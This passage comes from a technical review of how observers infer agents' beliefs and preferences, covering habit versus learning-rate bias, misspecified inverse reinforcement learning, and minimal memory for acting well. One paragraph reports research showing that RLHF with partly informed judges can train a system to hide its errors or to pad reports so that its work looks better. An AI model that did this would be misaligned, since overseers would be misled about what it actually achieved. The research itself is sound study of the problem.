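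After an error, the mice also seemed to become more likely to make the same error again. Suppose a mouse gives the pattern a weight of 2 and sees it on the right at strength 0.5, so that it turns the wheel correctly with probability 0.73. If it makes a mistake and the weight falls to 1.8, the probability drops to 0.71 the next time the same pattern appears. Errors had this kind of effect in the fitted rule, and when Liu and colleagues prohibited it in a standard learning rule, the predictions became much worse.

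The effect was also stable when they retrained the networks from different random starting points. However, they fitted one rule to many mice, and in their simulations, when animals followed different rules, the method recovered something in between. The fitted rule may therefore not describe any individual mouse. They also suggest that the harmful updates could come from forgetting or from a tendency to repeat choices. A mouse that repeats its last response to a pattern will also repeat its errors, and the network may represent this as learning in the wrong direction.

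### When a habit looks like a bias

A habit of repeating choices can make a person seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Suppose someone reacts equally to both but also tends to repeat their last choice. They choose the same option again after a success, and often after a failure too, out of habit. An analyst whose model leaves out habit will conclude that the failure hardly affected them, and will estimate a high learning rate for good outcomes and a low one for bad outcomes.

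Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, demonstrated this with simulated agents. When the agents had equal learning rates and a habit, a model without habit found unequal rates. The mistake also worked in reverse. When the agents had unequal rates and no habit, a model with equal rates found a habit. Their solution was to fit both at once:

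$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_A-Q_B)-\varphi(C_A-C_B)}}$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the values of the two options, which the agent updates by a delta rule with separate rates for good and bad surprises. $C_A$ and $C_B$ record how often the agent has recently chosen each option. After every choice, the record of the chosen option moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards 1, and the other moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. $\varphi$ measures the strength of the agent's habit of repeating recent choices. With $\tau=0.3$, three choices of A in a row raise its record from 0 to 0.66. If $\varphi=1.5$ and the options have equal values, the agent will then choose A again with probability 0.73, even if A failed all three times. On simulated agents, this combined model recovered the true learning rates and habit.

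Sugawara and Katahira then applied it to real people. In their own experiment, with 143 participants in each of two conditions, people appeared to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones when the model left out habit. The difference disappeared in the combined model, but not when they set $\tau$ to 1, so that only the last choice could influence the next. The habit built up over several choices, so a control that includes only the previous trial is too weak.

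In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) reported that people learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. They also reported that when people saw the rejected option's outcome as well, they learned more from outcomes that supported their choice. Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed these data and found no bias towards good outcomes when people saw only the result of their own choice. When people saw both results, the bias towards supporting outcomes was much weaker but still statistically detectable.

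In another dataset, Niv and colleagues had found a negativity bias: 16 people learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. Sugawara and Katahira ran the same test on these data by adding habit to the model. The estimated habit was close to zero, and the learning rates hardly changed. But the model with unequal learning rates did not fit reliably better than the simplest model with one rate. The task also offered a choice between certain and risky payoffs, so dislike of risk might have contributed to the apparent bias.

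Another test doesn't depend on getting the form of the habit right. Under the delta rule, the old value keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of its influence after each outcome. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 for good outcomes and 0.2 for bad ones, an earlier reward keeps half its influence after a success but four fifths after a failure. Unequal rates therefore make the effect of an earlier outcome depend on the latest one. A habit adds the same amount to the preference whatever the outcomes were, so it doesn't create this interaction. Sugawara and Katahira looked for the interaction in their own participants' choices and found no evidence of it.

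The problem also seems to arise in studies of mice. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, a tendency to repeat choices explained much of the animals' behaviour in a task where the better option changed from time to time. *A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* reports a learning rate 1.6 times as high for good outcomes as for bad ones in 13 mice that pressed levers for rewards. But allowing separate rates did not improve the fit, so the ratio alone is poor evidence of a bias.

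Repetition is less likely to explain Chan and colleagues' finding about liver offers. After a centre refused an offer, a bad outcome for the patient moved the centre towards accepting by more than a good outcome moved it towards refusing. A habit of repeating refusals would push the centre towards refusing after both outcomes, so it would make the reaction to bad outcomes look smaller and the reaction to good ones look larger.

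With only two options, a habit can be very hard to tell from learning. Collins therefore analysed tasks with three responses in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025), using seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and had to remember two to six pictures at a time. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people who made an error avoided the one they had previously chosen more often.

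People avoided their earlier errors when there were few pictures, but hardly at all when there were six. In two datasets, the errors they made late in learning tended to repeat earlier ones. Collins's best explanation combines a fast working memory, which uses good and bad outcomes but holds little and soon forgets, with a slow habit that strengthens every response a person makes, right or wrong. A model that also included ordinary reward learning fitted worse, although Collins does not rule out that such learning contributes a little.

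The habit comes to favour the correct key only because working memory steers people towards it, and each correct response then strengthens the habit. In simulations with only two options, Collins found that such a habit produced choices much like a reward learner's. An observer could easily mistake it for a memory of which option had brought more reward, although it records only which option the agent chose.

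## What an observer gets wrong by assuming the wrong updating rule

An observer who is wrong about how an agent updates will also misjudge what the agent wants and what it will do next. These errors are easy to calculate for the delta-rule agent that saw four successes and one failure. Its threshold was 0.65, so it refused when a late failure left its estimate at 0.616 and accepted when an early one left it at 0.844.

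An observer who assumes Bayes' rule thinks the agent's estimate was 0.714 both times. The refusal requires a threshold above 0.714 and the acceptance requires one below it, so no single threshold explains both, and the observer has to attribute the difference to noise. The observer must also assign the same probability of acceptance, $p$, to both choices, so it gives one refusal and one acceptance a joint probability of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. If the agent follows the logistic rule with $\kappa=20$, the true probability of this pair of choices is 0.65, so the observer mistakes a fairly consistent agent for an erratic one.

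If the observer sees only cases in which the failure came last, nothing looks inconsistent, and it will infer that the agent has a stricter standard. Suppose it knows $\kappa$ and sees many such decisions. Its estimate of the threshold will approach

$$\hat c=c+(v_{\text{Bayes}}-v_{\text{agent}})$$

so the whole error about the belief turns into an error about the preference. Here $\hat c$ is $0.65+0.714-0.616$, or about 0.75. Another observer who saw only early failures would put the same agent's threshold at 0.52. Similarly, a transplant centre that refuses livers after a recent death may seem to demand better organs than it used to, when its standard is the same and only its expectations have fallen.

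The observer who settled on 0.75 predicts well as long as every sequence has four successes followed by a failure. If the failure comes first, it predicts acceptance with probability 0.34, but the true probability is 0.98. Longer sequences can cause larger errors. After eighteen successes and then two failures, the observer puts the agent's estimate at 0.86 and the probability of acceptance at 0.91, but the actual values are 0.49 and 0.04.

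### Preferences inferred from a wrong model

Researchers have mostly studied such errors in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers from an agent's actions how much the agent wants each outcome. The observer usually assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the agent is more likely to take better actions. In most of these studies, the agent has faulty planning or a faulty model of the world rather than a faulty updating rule. But the observer makes a similar mistake, because it again attributes behavior to preferences when the behavior has another cause.

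*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that this person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's model also allows for temptation, so a person who wants to eat at the café may give in when the route passes the donut shop. The model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred it. Both figures are close to 50%, so they are better evidence that the three visits leave the preference uncertain than that the person prefers the café.

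False beliefs also affect what an observer can infer from an action. In another example, the person walks towards a closed noodle shop and then goes on to the café. The walk suggests that the person likes noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In 20 small random environments, an observer had to work out which of 64 possible reward functions an agent had. An observer that treated a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the agent's behaviour and gave each reward function a probability of 1/64.

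In one of their examples, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality thinks the agent considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same is true in the example of five outcomes. If the observer assumes a delta rule with a rate of 0.2 instead of the true 0.3, it infers a threshold of 0.67 from late failures and 0.56 from early ones. Both estimates are closer to the true threshold of 0.65 than the 0.75 and 0.52 it would infer by assuming Bayes' rule.

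An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't realise this will wrongly conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst possible one and learns the opposite of the true preference.

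### How a known bias can help

If the observer knows the bias, it can learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's random environments, this was true of seven of the eight biases at one or more strengths, given enough data. They found the same effect when they simulated a car merging into traffic, where the driver had one of four possible reward functions. The observer typically gave the true function a probability of 0.50 when the driver planned only three steps ahead, but 0.25, the same as guessing, when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

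The far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever its reward function was, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about that function. The short-sighted driver also merged there, except when it cared a lot about speed and went off the road to overtake. Noise can help inference for a similar reason. A perfectly rational agent always takes the better of two actions, but a noisy agent takes it more often when it is better by a larger margin, so its choices also reveal the size of the difference.

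A recency bias can be informative in the same way. A Bayesian with a threshold of 0.65 accepts after both orders of the five outcomes, so the observer learns only that its threshold is below 0.714. The delta-rule agent refuses after one order and accepts after the other. An observer who assumes Bayesian updating sees this difference as noise, but one who knows that the agent uses the delta rule can infer that its threshold is between 0.616 and 0.844.

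These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the bias and could give the observer the correct model. They are a reason to study people's biases, but they don't help an observer who has to guess what those biases are.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that in the worst case it does not. They constructed agents whose behaviour differed only slightly from the observer's model but led to very large errors. This construction is contrived, however, because it changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record. Under stronger assumptions, they proved that

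$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the agent's true preferences and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones. The agent's true action probabilities are $\pi^*$, and those in the observer's model are $\tilde\pi$. The average on the right is over the situations the agent actually encounters, and the constant $c$ measures how strongly the action probabilities depend on the preferences. The main condition is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it cannot become more attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

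Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on a game in which players land a spacecraft and the observer infers where the landing pad is. Ten people played, often misjudging gravity and crashing too early. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models of the players, from one that assumed nearly perfect play to one that matched the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

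Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the functions rank possible courses of action. They prove that an observer that is even slightly wrong about how the agent discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, can infer a reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

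The proof for discounting uses the fact that many reward functions produce the same behaviour. If an agent values a reward one step later at $\gamma$ times its present value, then adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to its reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ changes nothing it does, for any function $\Phi$. An observer who assumes a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ therefore cannot rule out a reward function with $\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ added to it. But if the agent's true factor is $\gamma_2$, this addition is not harmless, because it leaves an error of

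$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the error is only a hundredth of $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ can be a thousand times larger than any true reward.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. The objection is sound, but it matters more for an observer who allows any reward function than for one who has already narrowed the possibilities. In the landing game, only the position of the pad is unknown, so there is no room for an arbitrary $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. An observer who estimates one threshold is in a similar position, since its error in the threshold is no larger than its error about the agent's belief.

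Misjudging only the amount of noise in an agent's choices does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this mistake merely rescales the inferred rewards, and the loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that inference is robust to some errors when the observer's model allows for noise, but to essentially none when it assumes perfect choices. These results don't help an observer who mistakes a delta-rule agent for a noisy Bayesian, because the apparent noise then comes from the observer's error about the agent's beliefs.

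### Agents that are still learning

Hong and colleagues also tested agents that had not finished learning the landing game, and again found that better models gave better inferences. But each agent was a program that they had stopped training early, and it did not keep learning while the observer watched. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when an observer misunderstands how an agent reacts to new evidence.

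Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that an agent's learning eventually succeeds, without specifying its updating rule. They ask what an observer can infer from the agent's actions without seeing its rewards. For one kind of agent, they assume that the average reward it loses by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero. The observer can then identify the best action by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last. But the observer cannot learn how much better that action is, because such an agent may end up always choosing A whether A is worth slightly more than B or ten times as much.

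The observer can learn more from an agent that chooses by the softmax rule and whose estimates approach the true values. If such an agent chooses A 73% of the time and B 27%, A's value exceeds B's by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ divided by the sharpness of the agent's choices. The agent's early choices reflect wrong estimates, but its later choices eventually outweigh the early ones.

These guarantees do not extend to every agent with a recency bias. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, each action always gives the same reward in a given situation. If an option instead succeeds at random 80% of the time, a delta-rule agent with a learning rate of 0.3 has an estimate that keeps fluctuating around 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, however long it learns.

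### Forgetful users and partly informed judges

An AI assistant has to decide what a user's odd behaviour means before it can help. In the maze Zhu and colleagues used for their memory-decay model, very forgetful agents sometimes turn back to check which object they saw. An assistant that assumes perfect memory would have to read this as a mistake or a change of goal. Zhu and colleagues' assistant did not have to choose between these readings because it knew the user's goal, which never changed.

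Suppose instead that users change their goal on 5% of trips, and that they turn back whenever they change their goal or forget the object. A user with a 40% chance of forgetting the object at each step will have forgotten it after three steps 78% of the time, so forgetting is by far the more likely explanation. For a user with a 1% chance per step, that figure is only 3%, so a change of goal is more likely. The assistant could also offer a reminder, which should send a forgetful user back towards the original goal but make little difference to someone who now wants something else.

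A similar problem arises when developers train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's attempts at a task, and training favours the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when these people see only part of what the system did but the training method assumes they saw everything. The method then learns to reward what looks good to them. For example, if they take a record without error messages as a sign of success, training can reward a system for hiding its errors.

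Lang and colleagues prove that when this training produces a worse system than correct training would, the system has at least one of two faults. It makes people overestimate its work more than they otherwise would, or it sacrifices real performance so that they underestimate its work less. An assistant with the second fault might write long reports that nobody wants, just to show that it did the work.

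Lang and colleagues then gave the training method a correct model of what the judges believed. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard training had failed, although they put one of these successes down to luck. In the fourth case, the judges could not distinguish two outcomes that left the same record, so their judgments revealed only an average of the two values. If a judge thinks the outcomes are equally likely and treats the record as worth 2, the outcomes could be worth 2 each, or 4 and 0.

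Lang and colleagues show that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors about the judges' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But collecting more judgments will not remove these errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total error, with separate terms for the error about beliefs and the sampling error.

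### When a simple false rule does better

An observer could try to avoid all these mistakes by assuming no rule, but it then needs more data. Suppose it wants to predict the delta-rule agent's choices after four successes and one failure, which can come in any of five positions. The true probability of acceptance ranges from 0.34 when the failure is last to 0.98 when it is first. An observer that assumes the agent is Bayesian fits one probability to all five orders, while an observer that assumes no rule estimates a separate probability for each. The table gives their root-mean-square errors.

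| Decisions seen for each order | Bayesian observer | Observer without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Assuming the false rule gives the lower error only when the observer sees a single decision for each order, and that error never falls below 0.24. But twenty successes and failures can come in more than a million orders, so no observer will see them all. The observer therefore needs some way to generalise from one order to another, such as a neural network. Even the tiny networks fitted to animals' choices did worse than classical models when there were too few trials.

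*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) compared false models with learned ones. The study simulated twelve kinds of agent moving through grid mazes, six of which made noisy choices, and gave each observer 8,000 demonstrations. One observer had an exact planning algorithm and assumed that the agent planned perfectly. The others used a neural network to learn how the agent planned. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the preferences each observer inferred.

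| Simulated agent | Exact planner, assumes rationality | Network, some rewards known | Network, first trained on rational agents | Network, no such training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 2.6% |
| Short-sighted | 87.5% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 2.6% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 8.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 83.4% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 2.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 2.6% |

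The exact planner wrongly assumed that agents were rational, but it still did better than the networks on every biased agent without noise. It did very badly on several noisy ones. The networks were more dependable, but they lost accuracy because they only approximated planning. Even on a perfectly rational agent, they reached less than 90%, compared with 98% for the exact planner. More data might not have fixed this, so the study is better evidence about the effect of an inaccurate network than about overfitting.

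The last column shows why an observer should not be judged by its predictions. For the overconfident agent, the network without prior training predicted 73% of the agent's actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network first trained on rational agents and 26% for the exact planner, but the preferences it inferred were useless. A flexible model that isn't constrained to assume reasonable behaviour can combine wrong preferences with a wrong method of planning and still predict the right actions. For example, an agent that pursues what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and always picks the worst option by its own preferences.

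The networks that worked had extra information. One used 7,000 demonstrations in which the agent's goal was already known to learn how the agent planned, then applied this to 1,000 others. An experimenter can study updating rules in a similar way, by paying people for each success so that their goal is known, then learning how they react to outcomes. Records of liver offers provide no such cases, because nobody knows exactly how a transplant centre weighs a patient's survival against its other concerns.

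## Whether acting well requires a posterior in memory

A posterior is enough for acting well under uncertainty, but an agent can often do equally well while remembering much less. An observer therefore can't justify assuming Bayesian updating by arguing that any agent that performs well must keep a posterior.

### Why a posterior is enough

Suppose an agent has a correct model of its world and assigns probability $b(s)$ to each hidden state $s$. If action $a$ earns $R(s,a)$ in state $s$, its expected reward is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each next observation and, once the agent has that observation, its next belief. So if two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after either one, and the agent can treat them alike without losing expected reward. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate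 Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, trace this result to a 1965 paper by Åström.

A best guess about the hidden state is not always enough for acting well. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a lost robot may do best to ask for directions, but it cannot tell that it is lost if it tracks only its most probable location.

The result shows that the posterior preserves every distinction between pasts that could matter to the agent, but many of the distinctions it preserves may not matter. The agent in the earlier example sees five successes or failures and accepts an option if its estimate exceeds 0.65. If it decides only once, after the fifth outcome, a Bayesian with a uniform prior accepts after at most one failure, since its estimate is 0.714 after one failure and 0.571 after two. Another agent could always make the same decision by remembering only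 whether it has seen no failures, one failure, or more than one. Its memory would contain no probabilities and would have three possible values, compared with six for the final posterior.

### Keeping only what predicts reward

Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as a summary $z$ of the history $h$ that meets two conditions for every action $a$:

$$\mathbb E[R\mid h,a]=\mathbb E[R\mid z,a],\qquad P(z'\mid h,a)=P(z'\mid z,a)$$

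The summary must predict both the next reward $R$ and its own next value $z'$ as well as the full history does. An agent can provably plan optimally with any such summary. The posterior and the complete history are both examples. An earlier, stricter definition by Adlakha and colleagues also required the summary to predict the hidden state, but planning does not require this.

One of their examples is a machine that wears out and whose condition the operator can see only by stopping to inspect it. The operator needs to remember the machine's condition after the last inspection and how long ago that was. Someone who knew how fast such machines wear out could calculate a posterior from these two facts. But the operator can keep track of both without knowing the rate of wear, and can learn by trial and error how long to wait before the next inspection.

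An information state can also leave out facts that a posterior would include. If part of the world affects neither the rewards nor anything that does, the agent can ignore it. For example, a robot cleaning a room can ignore a television showing random pictures in the corner, though a posterior over the whole state of the room would include it.

Agents that learn their memory from data will satisfy the two conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an approximate information state, whose reward predictions are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and whose predictions of its own next value are wrong by at most $\delta$. If the errors are this small at each of $T$ steps, the agent's total expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

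$$2\Big(T\varepsilon+\delta\sum_{\tau=2}^{T}\rho_\tau\Big)$$

The factor $\rho_\tau$ measures how much an error in predicting the memory can matter from step $\tau$ onwards. When $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities, $\rho_\tau$ is half the range of the total reward the agent might still expect. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and both errors are 0.01. The loss over ten steps is then at most 0.65 out of a possible 10. Over a hundred steps, the bound is 51.5 out of 100, which guarantees little, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

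### The least memory that reproduces an expert's actions

An information state must contain enough to predict the result of every action, including those a competent agent would never take. An agent that only has to behave like a given expert may need to remember even less. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out how much less in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*.

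Their answer depends on which histories an agent can safely treat as the same. They call two histories compatible if the agent's current observation is the same after both, the expert would act the same way after both, and this remains true after any continuation that is possible for both. In the example of five outcomes, two histories with the same length and latest outcome are compatible if one has two failures and the other has three, because both lead to refusal whatever follows. After four outcomes, a history with no failures is not compatible with a history with one, because a failure on the fifth would lead to acceptance in the first case and refusal in the second.

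If an agent merges two incompatible histories by giving them the same memory, some sequence of events will make it act differently from the expert. If it merges only compatible histories, it can always act correctly, as long as the merged histories stay merged after the same new events. Li and colleagues prove that when compatibility divides all histories into separate groups, the smallest memory that suffices records only which group the agent's history is in. They measure the size of this memory by its entropy in bits, given what the agent can currently observe. For example, a fact with four equally likely values takes two bits to remember.

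They illustrate the theorem with a robot that briefly sees two cues. One indicates which side of an object to grasp, and the other indicates which of two slots to put it in. The robot then waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

| Stage | What the robot must still remember | Memory needed for the current action | Memory required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to grasp | Side and slot | 0 bits | 2 bits |
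| Waiting to place | Slot | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After placing | Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

While the robot waits, it behaves the same way whatever the cues were, but it has to remember what they showed for later. If the slot cue will appear again before the robot needs it, the robot can forget the slot until then. Two histories that differ only in the slot are then compatible, because the cue will distinguish them before the robot can make a mistake.

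Compatible histories do not always form separate groups. Suppose an agent can confuse history B with either A or C, but must not confuse A with C. If the three are equally likely, the minimum memory is 0.92 bits, and the agent reaches it whether it merges B with A or with C. Two agents can therefore behave identically and both use the least possible memory, yet group their histories differently.

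Li and colleagues also tested whether trained networks could succeed with so little memory. In one task, a robot arm probes an object and learns which of up to 512 possible masses it has. The mass affects how the arm moves and what it observes later, but never which action the expert chooses. The task therefore requires no memory during the grasp, whereas remembering one of 512 equally likely masses would take nine bits. The trained networks held at most 0.10 bits during the grasp, of which at most 0.04 concerned the mass, and completed 91–99% of the tasks. When Li and colleagues added a separate memory that had to identify the mass, it held another 4.1 to 6.0 bits, and the success rate was no higher, at 90–97%.

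In a second task, the expert's grasp depended only on which quarter of the range a hidden number fell in, and its placement depended only on which half. The task required two bits of information about the number whether there were 32 possible numbers or 512, and successful networks stored close to two bits in every case.

Training penalised these networks for storing information, but some still kept more than they needed. In one set of runs on the task with two cues, networks trained by plain imitation held 1.38 bits after the grasp, when only one was necessary. The theorem gives the least an agent must remember, and a person or animal may remember far more.

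An observer therefore cannot learn about beliefs that never affect the agent's actions. The expert with the robot arm would make the same choices whether it remembered the mass exactly or had forgotten it. Similarly, a transplant centre might refuse old livers from distant hospitals after several have failed. The centre may blame the donors' age or the long journeys, and an observer could not tell which from these refusals. The centre's response to an old liver from a nearby hospital might settle the question, because the two beliefs would then lead to different decisions.

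### Agents with many goals

An agent that faces more kinds of decision must remember more about its past to act well. In the extreme case, it has to accept or refuse bets on every hidden state at every price. If two pasts lead to different posteriors, some state is more probable after one than after the other. A bet priced between those two probabilities is worth taking after only one of the pasts, so the agent's memory has to distinguish them. Its memory must therefore contain enough information to determine the posterior, but that information can take another form, such as counts of successes and failures.

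*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that work in several environments. If two environments look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must generally have a different memory in each at that point. The paper also shows that if a memory contains enough information to estimate the agent's prospects for a range of related goals, one can approximately reconstruct from it how actions change the agent's surroundings.

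*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) goes further by allowing the agent to observe nothing. In part of the proof, the agent chooses between two goals about the hidden state and then moves mostly at random. To choose well, it must know the world's underlying probabilities, because they determine which goal random movement is more likely to achieve. But a network could keep this knowledge in its fixed weights rather than in a belief that it updates in memory as events unfold.

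### Posteriors decoded from trained networks

Even when a task does not require a posterior, training may produce one. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, using a task designed for mice. A mouse smells an odour and usually receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version of the task, 10% of the odours bring no reward, so the longer a mouse waits, the more it should suspect that none is coming. If no drop has come by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, the posterior probability of no reward is 18%. By the time 95% would have arrived, it is 69%.

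Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict future reward from the odours and rewards, without giving them the task's 25 hidden states. They then looked for a linear formula that would convert each network's activity into the posterior over those states. In networks with 50 units, training raised the share of the posterior's variation that the formula explained from 41% to 67% when some rewards were missing, and from 38% to 61% when every odour brought a reward.

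But networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, and their activity contained much less information about the posterior. So a network with spare capacity may develop something like a posterior even if its task doesn't require one. Neuroscientists had found that dopamine activity in mice resembles the prediction errors of a model that computes posteriors, but the networks' prediction errors were almost the same as that model's, so the resemblance is poor evidence that mice compute posteriors.

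*Echo of Bayes* (2025) reports a closer match. The researchers reconstructed posteriors from the memories of trained recurrent networks in two environments where the experimenter knew the true state and the agent did not. These posteriors closely matched the correct ones. The researchers hypothesize that such networks carry out approximate Bayesian inference.

Decoding a posterior from an agent's memory shows that the memory contains information about the posterior, but not that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the delta-rule agent with a rate of 0.3 sees five outcomes from an option whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A linear function of its estimate would explain 94% of the variation in a Bayesian's estimate, even though the agent gives more weight to recent outcomes and keeps no measure of uncertainty.

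The decoder may also compute much of the posterior itself. Hennig and colleagues recovered posteriors even from networks with suitable random connections, whose memory they had not trained. Such a network's activity carries traces of its recent inputs, which a fitted decoder can combine into many different quantities.

Changes in activity over time better distinguished trained networks from untrained, random ones. After an odour, a Bayesian has to allow for a reward for up to 14 time steps, but after a reward, another odour becomes possible after only 10. Every trained network likewise took longer to return to its resting state after an odour than after a reward, and the untrained networks did not. But even the smallest trained networks generally showed this pattern, so it is not evidence of a full posterior either.

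None of these tests shows that a network *acts* on the posterior that an observer can decode. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the part of the network's activity that encodes the posterior and check whether the network's actions change as a Bayesian agent's would.

Designers can also build a measure of uncertainty into the memory, but this may bring little benefit. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) tests a small network whose memory holds an explicit estimate and measure of uncertainty. The network had to guess a hidden label from noisy readings, with a small penalty for each extra reading. It scored 0.919 on average, compared with 0.924 for a network with an ordinary recurrent summary. When the readings were noisier than in training, it scored 0.650 and the ordinary network scored 0.643. These differences are within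 the variation between three training runs. The task was also a weak test of what memory should contain, because a network without any memory scored 0.909 in the original task.

### Memories that update linearly

Many successful AI systems use linear recurrent memory, which computes each new memory by multiplying the old one by a matrix and adding a term for the latest input. Bayes' rule is not linear, so it is surprising that these memories work well in partially observable tasks. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by taking logarithms. If $w_k$ lists the logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities of the hidden states after $k$ observations, Bayes' rule becomes

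$$w_k=\log\big(T\exp(w_{k-1})\big)+\log \ell(y_k)$$

$T$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $\ell(y_k)$ lists how probable the latest observation is in each state. The first term is generally not linear. But if every state always leads to one particular next state, and no two states lead to the same one, then $T$ only reorders the entries. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves

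$$w_k=Tw_{k-1}+\log \ell(y_k)$$

A linear memory can therefore hold an exact posterior in such a world, stored as logarithms. Zhao and colleagues extend the result to worlds in which several states can lead to the same next state.

For a world that usually follows a fixed pattern but departs from it with a small probability of order $\varepsilon$, they propose a different linear memory. In the simplest case, where $P$ reorders the states according to the usual pattern, its updating rule is

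$$w_k=(1-\delta)\,Pw_{k-1}+\delta\log \ell(y_k)$$

This is a delta rule applied to the logarithms of the evidence. With a suitable $\delta$, the error rate of its best guess about the current state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. The exact posterior's error rate does too.

The memory's best guess can be good even when the probabilities it implies are far from the posterior. Suppose there are two almost unchanging states, and ten signals in a row favour the same one, each with an 80% chance of being right. A Bayesian who started from even odds would be more than 99.99% sure. With $\delta=0.1$, the linear memory implies a probability of only 71%, which would never exceed 80% however many more signals agreed. This does no harm if the agent only has to name the likelier state, but an agent deciding whether to pay for another signal would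 pay too often if it used 71% as its probability.

### When another rule does better than Bayes' rule

All the results in favour of the posterior assume that the agent's model of the world is right. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that when the model is wrong, an agent can learn to predict better by not following Bayes' rule. Their agent moves its belief only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior:

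$$q_{\text{new}}=q+\gamma\,\big(B(q,x)-q\big)$$

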